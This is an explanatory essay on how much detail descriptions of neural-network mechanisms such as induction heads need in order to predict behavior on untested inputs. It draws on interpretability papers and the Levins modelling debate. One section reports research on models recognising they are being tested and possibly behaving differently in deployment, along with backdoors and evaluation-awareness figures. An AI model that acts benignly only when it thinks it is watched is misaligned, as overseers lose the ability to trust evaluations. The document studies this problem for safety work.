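# How much detail a description of a neural network's mechanism needs to predict behavior on untested inputs

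## What a description of a network mechanism says, and why it is used to extrapolate

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network performs well on example data, so nobody writes down the method by which the finished network solves its task. Researchers can print out every weight and run the network on any input, yet still lack an explanation of how it works that a person could follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one by studying the computations inside the network. A typical finding is "this part copies earlier words forward", and researchers often use such findings to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. The reliability of these predictions depends a good deal on how much detail the description contains.

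*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts mechanistic research with purely behavioral study. A behavioral researcher treats the network as a black box and records its output for each input in a finite test set. A mechanistic researcher also examines the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input, and can do so at several levels of detail.

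### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training lowers the loss, which for a single prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if the network gave that token a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave it a probability of 1/1,024.

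*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of decomposing transformers that much later work relies on. At each token position, the network holds a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A final matrix converts the sum into logits. Because the components add their contributions, a researcher can estimate how much each one raised or lowered the logit of a given token.

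Some layers, called MLP layers, process each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. What a head adds at position i is

out(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, V is a fixed matrix of learned weights, and A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j. The attention shares come from a second fixed matrix Q:

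A(i, j) = exp(xᵢ · Q xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ · Q xₖ)

Researchers call Q the QK part of the head (for "query" and "key"), and it determines which tokens the head attends to. V is the OV part ("output" and "value"), and it determines what the head passes on from a token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. The denominator complicates prediction because it sums over all the positions the head can attend to, so the attention one token receives depends on every other token in the text so far.

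A transformer with no attention layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". With one attention layer, a head can also use a single earlier token to adjust the prediction. Two layers allow a more general mechanism. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token. A head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the vector at "sat" also encodes that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", a head in the later layer, called an induction head, attends strongly to positions that "cat" preceded, here "sat", and raises the logit of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes the induction head's rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and notes that it applies whatever A and B are.

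Olsson and colleagues infer from that rule that induction heads can "in some sense work out of distribution", meaning on text that differs systematically from the training data, as long as the early part of a text is statistically representative of the later part. This is a small extrapolation from a mechanism to untested inputs. They had traced the two-head mechanism through the weights of two-layer networks without MLP layers, but the same analysis is much more complicated in large models. For larger models, they therefore defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it makes [B] more likely after [A][B] … [A]. This definition does not specify how the head finds the match.

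### Checking a description by intervening

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of a given behavior. The two heads in the "cat" example form one.

Ablation means replacing part of the network's internal activity, for instance with zeros or an average value, and observing what changes. If the network stops completing repeated phrases after a researcher ablates a head, the behavior depended on that head.

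In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. This helps locate the relevant information in the network.

An interchange intervention is a patch whose result is predicted in advance from a description of the mechanism. Suppose a network adds three digits, and a researcher thinks it sums the first two and then adds the third. The researcher runs it on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 1 + 7 + 5, finds the internal value that supposedly holds the partial sum, and copies it from the second run into the first. If the description is right, the network should now output 12, which is 8 + 4.

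Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description counts as correct. The researcher matches each variable in the simple algorithm to a part of the network, and the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every swap changes the output of both in the same way. In practice, researchers test only a sample of swaps, on inputs from a distribution they choose.

None of these methods gives conclusive results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. Patching results can depend on the replacement input and the metric. An intervention can also show that a component matters without determining which of several accounts of what it does is correct.

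### Levels of detail

The level of detail, or grain, of a description is how finely it distinguishes one internal process from another. A common starting point is the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. For an induction head, the goal might be to predict repetition, the algorithm to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, and the implementation a series of matrix multiplications on a chip.

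Within the algorithm level there are many grades. Three descriptions of the same head:

- It copies information from earlier tokens.
- It copies the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.
- It copies that token and gives it at least 90% of its attention.

Each line refines the one above it, because it implies that line and rules out more. Coverage (the share of inputs for which the description is true) never increases down the list, and specificity (how much the description rules out) never decreases.

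The complete set of weights determines a network's output on every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasize that researchers already have this knowledge and that it is not obvious how to get from it to prediction and control. The obvious way to derive an output from the weights is to run the network on the input, which is just another test. A mechanism description is useful for extrapolation when it is much shorter than the network and still lets researchers predict what the network does on many inputs at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression for much the same reason.

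Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish between a behaviorally faithful description, which gives the same outputs as the network, and an explanatorily faithful one, whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations. Explanatory faithfulness is the stronger property, and one would expect it to be a better guide to new inputs, since two processes can give the same outputs on every test and still differ on other inputs. But they define it relative to a data distribution, so a description can be explanatorily faithful on the tested distribution and false outside it.

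### The argument from tested to untested inputs

Written out, the inference runs as follows.

1. Mechanism M produced the network's outputs on the tested inputs.
2. M produces behavior B.
3. M will also handle the new input.
4. So the network will show behavior B on the new input.

The argument is valid as long as M means the same thing throughout. Whether its premises are believable depends on how much detail M contains, as the induction head illustrates.

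| Premise | Loose M: "copies an earlier token" | Detailed M: "gives at least 90% of its attention to the token after the last occurrence, and raises its logit enough to make it the top prediction" |
|---|---|---|
| M produced the tested outputs | Fairly easy to support with simple interventions | Needs finer interventions, and some tested inputs will turn out not to fit |
| M produces B | Weak, because it is unclear which token the head copies | Close to a deduction |
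| M will handle the new input | Very likely | Doubtful, because small changes to the text can break it |

Suppose the new text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat slept. The cat". Two tokens, "sat" and "slept", have followed "cat". Attention shares sum to one, so if the head divides its attention about evenly between them, the detailed description is false for this text. The loose description is still true, but it gives no reason to expect "sat" rather than "slept".

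A researcher can easily hide this problem by letting M mean different things at different steps. They might show by ablation that a copying head matters on some new kind of text, then predict the output from the exact rule worked out on the old kind. Each claim may be true of some mechanism, but not necessarily of the same one.

To predict behavior on a new input, a researcher must also know in advance that M will handle it. Running the network and inspecting its activations would show this, but the run also produces the output, leaving nothing to predict. The researcher therefore needs a condition that can be checked on the input itself, such as "the current token has appeared exactly once before". The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as separate things to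 explain. Extrapolation requires knowing both the causes, to establish that M will handle the input, and the effects, to establish that B follows.

### Why researchers do not rely on tests alone

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, so any test set covers only a tiny fraction of them. Sampling works well enough for common failures. If a tester draws a million prompts at random from the distribution the model will receive in use, and none causes a failure, the failure rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times in that day. The bound also does not apply to prompts from a different distribution.

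A model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behavior, warns that a system capable of both deception and test recognition could look benign in evaluations and act differently once deployed. More test prompts of the same sort would not help, because the process that handles them may not run in deployment. Anthropic reported more frequent signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected they were being tested than it did for its other recent models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says this makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

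Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. They say that predicting behavior in new situations is arguably impossible without knowledge of the internals. Their examples include backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. Testing misses a backdoor if the tests never include the trigger, but someone who understood the mechanism might still find it.

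Their most ambitious proposal is to predict what a model cannot do from the mechanisms it lacks. If researchers could break a network into components and be sure they had found them all, even basic descriptions might reveal that none relates to bioweapons. They could then predict that the model probably cannot give instructions for making bioweapons. Loose descriptions help here because ruling out a broad type of mechanism also rules out every more detailed version of it. The difficulty is in finding every component, since one missed component would undo the conclusion. Sharkey and colleagues think the strong form of the claim requires substantial progress in both finding and describing components. They wrote in 2025 that the field had so far produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in practice.

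*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of 2024 work on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, raises the related hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety". The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few "features", many of which a person can label. They acknowledge that such an analysis gives assurance only if it holds off-distribution. They are optimistic partly because features learned purely from text also responded appropriately to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussion of vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. These observations, which the researchers call very preliminary, are evidence that the labels still apply to new kinds of input, but they do not establish that the features' effects on behavior also carry over.

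### Internal evidence in published safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses mechanistic evidence to link internal mechanisms to observable safety behavior. No public safety case from 2025 or 2026 seems to derive a claim about untested inputs from a specified mechanism. The closest is Anthropic's argument about its Claude models, which uses evidence from the models' internals as one of several kinds of evidence.

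Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on the company's alignment assessment, its investigation of a model's conduct. Another is that the expected harm from undetected misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Both claims extend beyond the tested inputs, since anything undetected lies outside what the testers saw.

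The internal methods in these assessments mostly yield short verbal labels. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (maps of which features influenced which on a given prompt) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models used in the audit of the same model. One translates an activation into a sentence, and the other reconstructs the activation from that sentence. The sentences revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful sentences, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.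 For the later Claude Mythos Preview, the summary *White-Box Interpretability* lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass".

Mythos 5.2 is the clearest example of what a label at this level of detail can support. A judge model scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each model, which reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that, according to the card, the claims about undetected misalignment are somewhat weaker than before because the model is more capable, but Anthropic keeps its conclusions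 because it considers them overdetermined.

"Treats the situation as a test" is a loose description. A judge can apply it to any transcript, but it does not specify how the model behaves as a result, and cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The label is still enough to cast doubt on an extrapolation, because if a process that responds to signs of testing shaped the choices in many audits, there is less reason to expect the same process in deployment. Predicting behavior in deployment requires measuring the effect. Apollo Research asks for outside evaluators to have access to model internals partly so that they can measure it by altering a model's activations during an alignment test and seeing how its behavior changes.

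## How coverage trades against specificity

A label such as "treats the situation as a test" fits many transcripts because it implies little about what the network will do. A more specific label would let the researcher predict more but would fit fewer transcripts. Probability theory guarantees that adding detail to a label can't increase the share of transcripts it fits, but doesn't determine how much that share falls.

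Take a distribution D over inputs, for instance passages picked at random from the web. The coverage of a description is the probability that it is true of a random draw from D. A refinement d′ implies the description d that it refines, so every input that fits d′ also fits d, and

coverage(d′) ≤ coverage(d)

The same rule makes "it rained and the train was late" no more probable than "it rained". The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the added detail holds on practically every input that fits d. The inequality doesn't depend on anything about neural networks, so no experiment could overturn it.

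A conditional description is trivially true of any input that doesn't meet its condition. For example, "If the current token has appeared before, the output is the token that followed it" is true of every text in which the current token is new. A researcher could therefore get almost complete coverage by choosing a condition that hardly ever holds, so it makes more sense to count only the inputs that meet the condition and also fit the conclusion. Adding a condition can also make a description longer but weaker. If a researcher adds "and the text is in English" to the if-clause above, the shorter version already implies the new sentence.

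Specificity needs a baseline, meaning a view of how likely each outcome was before anyone consulted the description. The simplest baseline treats all V tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely. If the description leaves S of them open, then

specificity = log₂(V / S) bits

and each halving of the open outcomes adds one bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define a closely related quantity called precision: the expected log-probability of the data if the explanation is true. When an explanation makes S outcomes equally likely, its precision is −log₂ S, which differs from the specificity above only by the constant log₂ V.

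Bits about a network's internals are harder to count because there is no obvious baseline for a vector with thousands of entries, so the example below counts only bits about the output. Some refinements add no output bits and make a description cover fewer inputs, such as adding "and the head gives that token at least 90% of its attention" to a description that already specifies the output token. The extra detail may still help a researcher work out which new inputs the mechanism will handle.

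### A worked example

The coverage figures in this example are invented. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and its output is the token it ranks highest. Every text in D contains 200 distinct tokens. The "last match" is the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Each description in the table refines the one above it.

| Description | Outcomes left open | Specificity | Coverage | Coverage × specificity |
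|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context: the output is one of the distinct tokens in the context | 200 of 50,000 | 8.0 bits | 40% | 3.2 bits |
| Last match: the output is the token that followed the last match | 1 of 50,000 | 15.6 bits | 10% | 1.6 bits |
| Last match with probability: as above, and the model gives that token a probability within a stated interval 0.01 wide | 1 of 5,000,000 | about 22 bits | 0.1% | 0.02 bits |

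The context description narrows the output by a factor of 250, which is about 8 bits (log₂ 250). The stated interval is one of a hundred of equal width, which adds about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100).

The last column is the average number of bits per input that a researcher gains by using the description wherever it is true and making no prediction elsewhere. Moving from the context description to the last-match description halves this average, because coverage falls by a factor of four while the bits slightly less than double. The last-match description would need to cover about 20% of inputs to equal the context description's average. If the description also includes the probability, the researcher knows a great deal about one output in a thousand and nothing about the rest.

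Those averages assume that the researcher can tell in advance which inputs fit, which, as the extrapolation argument showed, requires a condition checkable on the input itself. Without one, the best the researcher can do is hedge. For the context description, that means putting 40% of the probability on the 200 context tokens and 60% on everything else. When the output comes from the context, each of those tokens has 100 times its baseline probability, a gain of 6.6 bits. When it doesn't, the true token has only 0.6 times its baseline probability, a loss of 0.7 bits. The average gain is 0.4 × 6.6 − 0.6 × 0.7, or about 2.2 bits instead of 3.2. The same calculation gives 1.1 bits for the last-match description and 0.01 with the probability included. A researcher who predicts a context token every time does much worse, since a single output from outside the context has probability zero under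 that prediction.

This comparison depends heavily on the uniform baseline. Real text repeats itself, so even a crude predictor gives extra probability to tokens that have already appeared. Suppose such a predictor gives the 200 context tokens a combined probability of 30% and the token after the last match 0.5%. Measured against it, the context description is worth only 1.7 bits and the last-match description 7.6. Multiplying by coverage gives about 0.70 and 0.76, so the more detailed description now scores slightly higher. A ranking by coverage times bits therefore means little without a stated baseline. The product also doesn't reflect what the researcher needs. If someone must predict one particular text and knows that it fits the last-match description, it doesn't matter that 90% of other texts don't fit.

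A tolerance band recovers some of the lost coverage. If the stated interval runs from 0.93 to 0.94, a researcher can widen it to 0.9–1.0, which leaves 3.3 of the extra 6.6 bits, or to 0.5–1.0, which leaves 1 bit. If coverage rises to 2% with the first band and 7% with the second, coverage times specificity rises from 0.02 to about 0.4 and 1.2, respectively. Each doubling of the width removes exactly one bit, so for a description with about 20 bits of specificity, doubling increases this product if it raises coverage by more than about a twentieth of its current value. Widening the band brings the description closer to the less detailed one, but coverage can't exceed 10%, because every version still implies that the output is the token after the last match.

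### Descriptions that divide the process differently

The inequality applies only when one description implies the other. Compare two more descriptions of the same imaginary model, again with invented coverage:

- The output is one of the 25 distinct tokens in the most recent sentence. This is worth 11.0 bits, and its coverage is 15%.
- The output is one of the 5 tokens that have followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This is worth 13.3 bits, and its coverage is 22%.

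The description based on matching has better coverage and is more specific than the one based on recency. Neither description implies the other, because a token from the latest sentence need not have followed the current token before, and a token that did may be hundreds of words back. A researcher who began with recency and refined it ("the last sentence", "the last ten tokens", "the last noun") would lose coverage at each step and might conclude that detailed descriptions of this model must be narrow. That mistake would come partly from sorting tokens by recency when the model selects them by matching.

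A detailed description may have low coverage for two reasons. The network may do many different things, in which case any short, detailed description will be narrow. Or the researcher may have drawn the distinctions in the wrong places. The researcher can't tell which is true from coverage and specificity figures for a single series of refinements, but can sometimes find out by dividing the process in a different way.

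### Fewer tests for each claim

Finer descriptions also spread the test evidence more thinly. Suppose a researcher runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%. Solving for it gives the formula that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive for small clinical trials:

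p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above about 30 this is close to 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations that reported no major blood vessel injuries leading to death or loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

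Now suppose that the researcher's description separates 100 variants of the mechanism, each handling an equal class of inputs. Each class has 30 tests, so the exact bound for any one class considered alone is 9.5%. Drug-safety specialists face the same problem with age and sex groups. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three applies separately to each group. If the researcher wants 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold together, a simple correction allows each one only a 0.05% chance of error, which raises the bound per class to about 22%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% for every class, at the ordinary 95% confidence for each, would take about 300,000 tests.

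None of this matters if the network receives the same mix of inputs in use as in testing. The overall failure rate is the average of the class rates, weighted by how often each class comes up. The 3,000 pooled tests bound that average at 0.1% however the failures are spread across the classes, even if the researcher doesn't know the classes exist.

A bound on a description's overall failure rate may not hold when the mix of inputs shifts. If its predictions fail on 10% of the inputs in one class, and that class makes up 1% of all inputs, the class adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the class grew to half of all inputs, it would add 5 points. Testing gives no bound on the failure rate for a class that was never sampled, and random samples often miss rare classes. If a class makes up one input in 5,000, a random sample of 3,000 will contain no example of it about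 55% of the time.

Extrapolating to new kinds of input mostly means predicting behavior on a different mix of inputs or on untested classes, so the loose description's 0.1% is less relevant there. To apply that figure, the researcher has to show that the 100 variants fail for the same reasons and at similar rates, so that testing one also gives evidence about the others. The variants could all involve copying and still fail for different reasons or at different rates.

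The formula also assumes independent tests. If a researcher generates 3,000 prompts by filling names into 100 templates, and prompts from the same template nearly always succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than 3,000.

Dividing inputs into classes doesn't by itself explain why a network behaves as it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat clustering, in which the network's response to one typical member stands in for its response to the whole cluster, as a primitive kind of explanation. Researchers can adjust its simplicity by changing the number of clusters, and they can check it against the network, but it identifies no causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect that it may generalize poorly if outliers distort the clusters. A description of the mechanism could improve on this by explaining why certain inputs belong in the same class, and that explanation might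 extend to untested inputs.

### Leaving a detail out, or claiming that it doesn't matter

Researchers simplify descriptions by omitting details or by idealizing them, and the two are easy to confuse. "The head copies a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token" omits which occurrence the head uses when there are several. Adding "and it makes no difference to the output which one" idealizes that detail. The idealized description sounds just as simple, but it makes an extra claim about the network, so it is a refinement of the first description, with equal or lower coverage. The extra claim can make it false on every input where the detail comes up, while the first description stays true however the detail turns out.

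How a researcher should test a description depends on whether it omits a detail or idealizes by treating the detail as irrelevant. Evidence that an attention head copies tokens supports the omission. To support the idealization, the researcher has to vary the omitted detail and check that the output stays the same, for example by resampling, which replaces the relevant activity with activity from another input. Descriptions of circuits usually include an idealization. Saying that certain heads produce a behavior, rather than take part in it, implies that the rest of the network contributes little, which may be true for the tested prompts but not for others.

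Adding detail can unintentionally turn an omission into an idealization. The ecologist Richard Levins gives an example in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993). "Plant growth needs nutrients" is general and realistic, but if a modeler names zinc and magnesium as the nutrients, leaving out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium becomes "a serious misrepresentation", because nutrients missing from the list now look unimportant. A list of two attention heads can mislead in the same way. "The network uses earlier text" implies nothing about any particular head, but once a researcher names two, a reader will assume that the others don't matter much.

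Levins also described how to avoid the false claim without adding detail, by restricting where the description applies. The equation dN/dt = rN, in which a population N grows at a constant rate r per head, is badly wrong for most populations because it ignores crowding. Bacteriologists still use it to tell species apart, during the phase of growth in which it holds by definition. They openly give up generality for realism and precision. Similarly, a researcher describing a copying head can state the range of texts on which the rule holds and claim nothing beyond it.

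### Levins and his critics

Those remarks come from a long argument over whether model builders face a real trade-off. Levins (1966) started it with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, an essay on how to model populations that change through genetics, ecology and environment at once. He first considers the brute-force approach of writing down everything. That might take 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers couldn't solve the equations, and a solution would mean nothing to readers.

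Modelers therefore simplify. Levins thought they couldn't maximize generality, realism and precision in one manageable model, and he described three strategies, each of which gives up one of these. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few factors that mattered for one organism's short-term behavior and got exact, testable predictions for that case. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They used general predator-prey equations that left out time lags and crowding, in the hope that the errors would cancel or stay small. Levins himself preferred to give up precision. His models specified only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so they predicted inequalities, such as whether a trait would be greater in tropical or temperate species.

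Richard Levins recognized that general models are imprecise. They omit factors that have small effects, or that have large effects only in rare cases. They leave the exact form of a relationship open. They also merge different causes into one quantity, so a model of "environmental uncertainty" doesn't distinguish variable weather from patchy food. Omitting the rare factors with large effects is the most dangerous of these for predicting untested inputs, because a random test sample is likely to miss them too.

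Levins recommended checking whether a result depends on a model's simplifications by deriving it from several models that simplify in different ways but share a core assumption. He called the result robust if all the models imply it, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His 1993 reply explains the logic. Let C be the shared core and V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that vary between models. If C together with each V implies a result R, and the Vs cover every possibility, then C alone implies R.

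Comparing several accounts of a network's mechanism identifies predictions that don't depend on the details where the accounts differ. Take a head that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. One account has it copy from the most recent occurrence, another from the earliest, and a third from the one with the longest matching stretch of text before it. For "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", all three predict "sat", since "cat" has appeared only once before, so a researcher can make that prediction without knowing which account is right. With two earlier occurrences, the accounts can disagree. Even a shared prediction may be wrong if the comparison leaves out a plausible alternative. Levins gave the example of a theorem that fast-growing populations have a lower average size. Two different models supported it, but adding a single term for outside predation to one of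 them could reverse the result.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the essay in 1993. By their definitions, a model is more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect. They compared dN/dt = rN with dN/dt = rN + αN², where α measures the effect of crowding. The longer equation includes the shorter one as the case α = 0, so it is at least as general, and it is more realistic because it accounts for crowding. They concluded that generality and realism don't have to trade off. They also pointed out that if every model in a set is false, agreement among them doesn't make the shared result true.

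Levins accepted the algebra of the crowding example but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a biologist who adds a factor to a model has to look for it, measure it and perhaps exclude it by experiment, and that even slight crowding leads to qualitatively different behavior from no crowding. He also said he had never claimed that the three properties can't increase together. He drew the available models as a region on a graph with one criterion on each axis. A poor model inside the region can be improved on both criteria, but a model on the boundary can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. The exception would be a rectangular region, where a single model in the corner is best on both, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who thought population biology looked like that. He replied to the point about false models that their variable parts may be false while their common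 core is true.

The crowding example is an ordinary case of the inequality. With α left free, the longer equation fits more populations and rules out fewer growth curves, so the shorter equation is the refinement. Fixing α at a measured number makes the longer equation specific again, but it then no longer fits populations with a different α. Orzack and Sober granted that a model with its numbers filled in is less general than the same model without them, but called the point trivial. Logic does guarantee it, but it is also the only part of the dispute that holds for every model.

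Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, describe three kinds of trade-off between two qualities. In a strict trade-off, raising one always lowers the other. In an increase trade-off, the two can't both rise at once, but one can rise while the other stays the same. In a Levins trade-off, the two can't both be at their maximum. They used these terms to examine trade-offs between precision and two kinds of generality, one concerning the actual systems a model applies to and the other the possible ones. When a description is refined in steps, its coverage and specificity form an increase trade-off. The trade-off isn't strict, because a detail that holds on every covered input adds specificity without reducing coverage. Between descriptions that divide the process differently, there is at most a Levins trade-off.

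Several later writers think that Levins never meant to state a law. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends his thesis as a claim about the practice of building models, in which people with severe limits study complex systems. Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, reads the essay mainly as a justification for using several idealized models together. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, holds that Levins argued only that a model with all three qualities at their maximum would be unmanageable, and that he treated specificity, not realism, as the opposite of generality. The 1966 text fits this reading, since Levins calls there for manageable models, but his 1993 restatement omits the qualification. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* similarly treats a related trade-off as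 something modelers handle case by case, not as a strict theoretical limit.

Neural networks make the practical reading of Levins's trade-off more convincing. A network's full set of weights fixes its output on every input, so the weights have both complete coverage and maximum specificity. Two of Levins's three objections to brute force don't apply, because the weights are known exactly and a computer can run the network on any input. His third objection, that the result would mean nothing to a person, still holds. Across all possible descriptions, the trade-off therefore comes from requiring a short one. How much coverage a short description loses as it becomes more specific depends on the network, and researchers have to measure it.

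## Token copying described at increasing levels of detail

Researchers have described token copying at several levels of detail. In one small network, they scored six descriptions of the same attention heads on the same data. The scores show how much accuracy a description loses as it rules out more possibilities.

### The behavioral definition

For larger models, Olsson and colleagues use a behavioral definition with two tests on repeated random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens. In copying, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens rules out copying heads that attend to any earlier word that would fit well next. On ordinary text, these heads are hard to distinguish from heads that match prefixes, because a word that followed "the" once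 will often fit after "the" again. In a random string, no token fits better than another, so a head can pass only by using the repetition.

The definition gives the direction of an effect but not its size. Olsson and colleagues report that heads fall along a continuum on both tests, with a clear group far above chance, so counting induction heads requires a cutoff. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) sets it at 0.3 on a score of induction behavior. At that cutoff, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, while models with an added component for copying had four and copied better. The ordinary models also copied less well as the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated text grew. The definition doesn't cover distance, so a researcher who knows only that a model contains induction heads can't tell whether it will reproduce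 a string from several pages back.

The definition also doesn't specify what happens when the match is inexact. Olsson and colleagues suspected that in large models the same heads match tokens that are merely similar. Such a head could translate a sentence by finding the foreign counterpart of the current word and promoting the translation of the word that came after it. They gave examples but couldn't prove the mechanism, and they rated their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) added evidence from ablation. Removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores hurt performance on tasks taught by examples in the prompt much more than removing the same number of random heads did. The paper concludes that the heads use "fuzzy" matching.

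Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two kinds of induction head working in parallel. Token-level heads copy one token at a time, while concept-level heads attend to the ends of words that span several tokens and copy each word as a unit. When the team ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased where they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Copying nonsense tokens, which a model can only do verbatim, depended on the token-level heads. The description "the model copies earlier text" fits both kinds of head. If a researcher tests it only on ordinary sentences, the concept-level heads may have produced much of the copying, so those tests are weak evidence that the model can copy a serial number.

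### Rare tokens

Olsson and colleagues claim that induction works for any tokens. This is an idealization, though they add that some heads may specialize in certain kinds of token.

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested that claim on Pythia, a family of language models in a range of sizes, with checkpoints saved during training. In their literal sequence copying task, the prompt contains a random pattern, a target token, random filler and then the pattern again, and the model has to produce the target. After "lamp river seven coat dust moon lamp river seven", the right answer is "coat". The models could do this with random tokens, whose exact order they had almost certainly never seen in training. But they did worse when the patterns contained rarer tokens or when the researchers obscured the regularities in the pattern. The difference in performance between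 common and rare tokens tended to stabilize over training, while the difference between easier and harder versions of the same task typically persisted.

Niu and colleagues conclude that copying from context goes beyond memorization but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. Their result is evidence against the idealized description, but not against the looser one, that models tend to produce the token that followed the match. The drop in accuracy on rare tokens doesn't establish that a different mechanism handles them, because the same heads might copy them more weakly, or other parts of the network might favor competing tokens more strongly.

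### Six descriptions of two attention heads

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how well the standard account of induction heads fits two actual induction heads. The researchers used a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers, the type in which Elhage and colleagues had worked out the two-head mechanism. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token.

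They tested their descriptions with a method from Redwood's *Causal scrubbing*. The researcher writes down which facts about the input each part of the network is thought to use. If a head uses only the current token, its activity on any other text with the same current token should work equally well in place of the original activity. The method makes all such swaps at once, using randomly chosen texts, and measures how much the network's loss rises. A description that rules out more of the input as irrelevant allows more swaps, so it faces a harder test.

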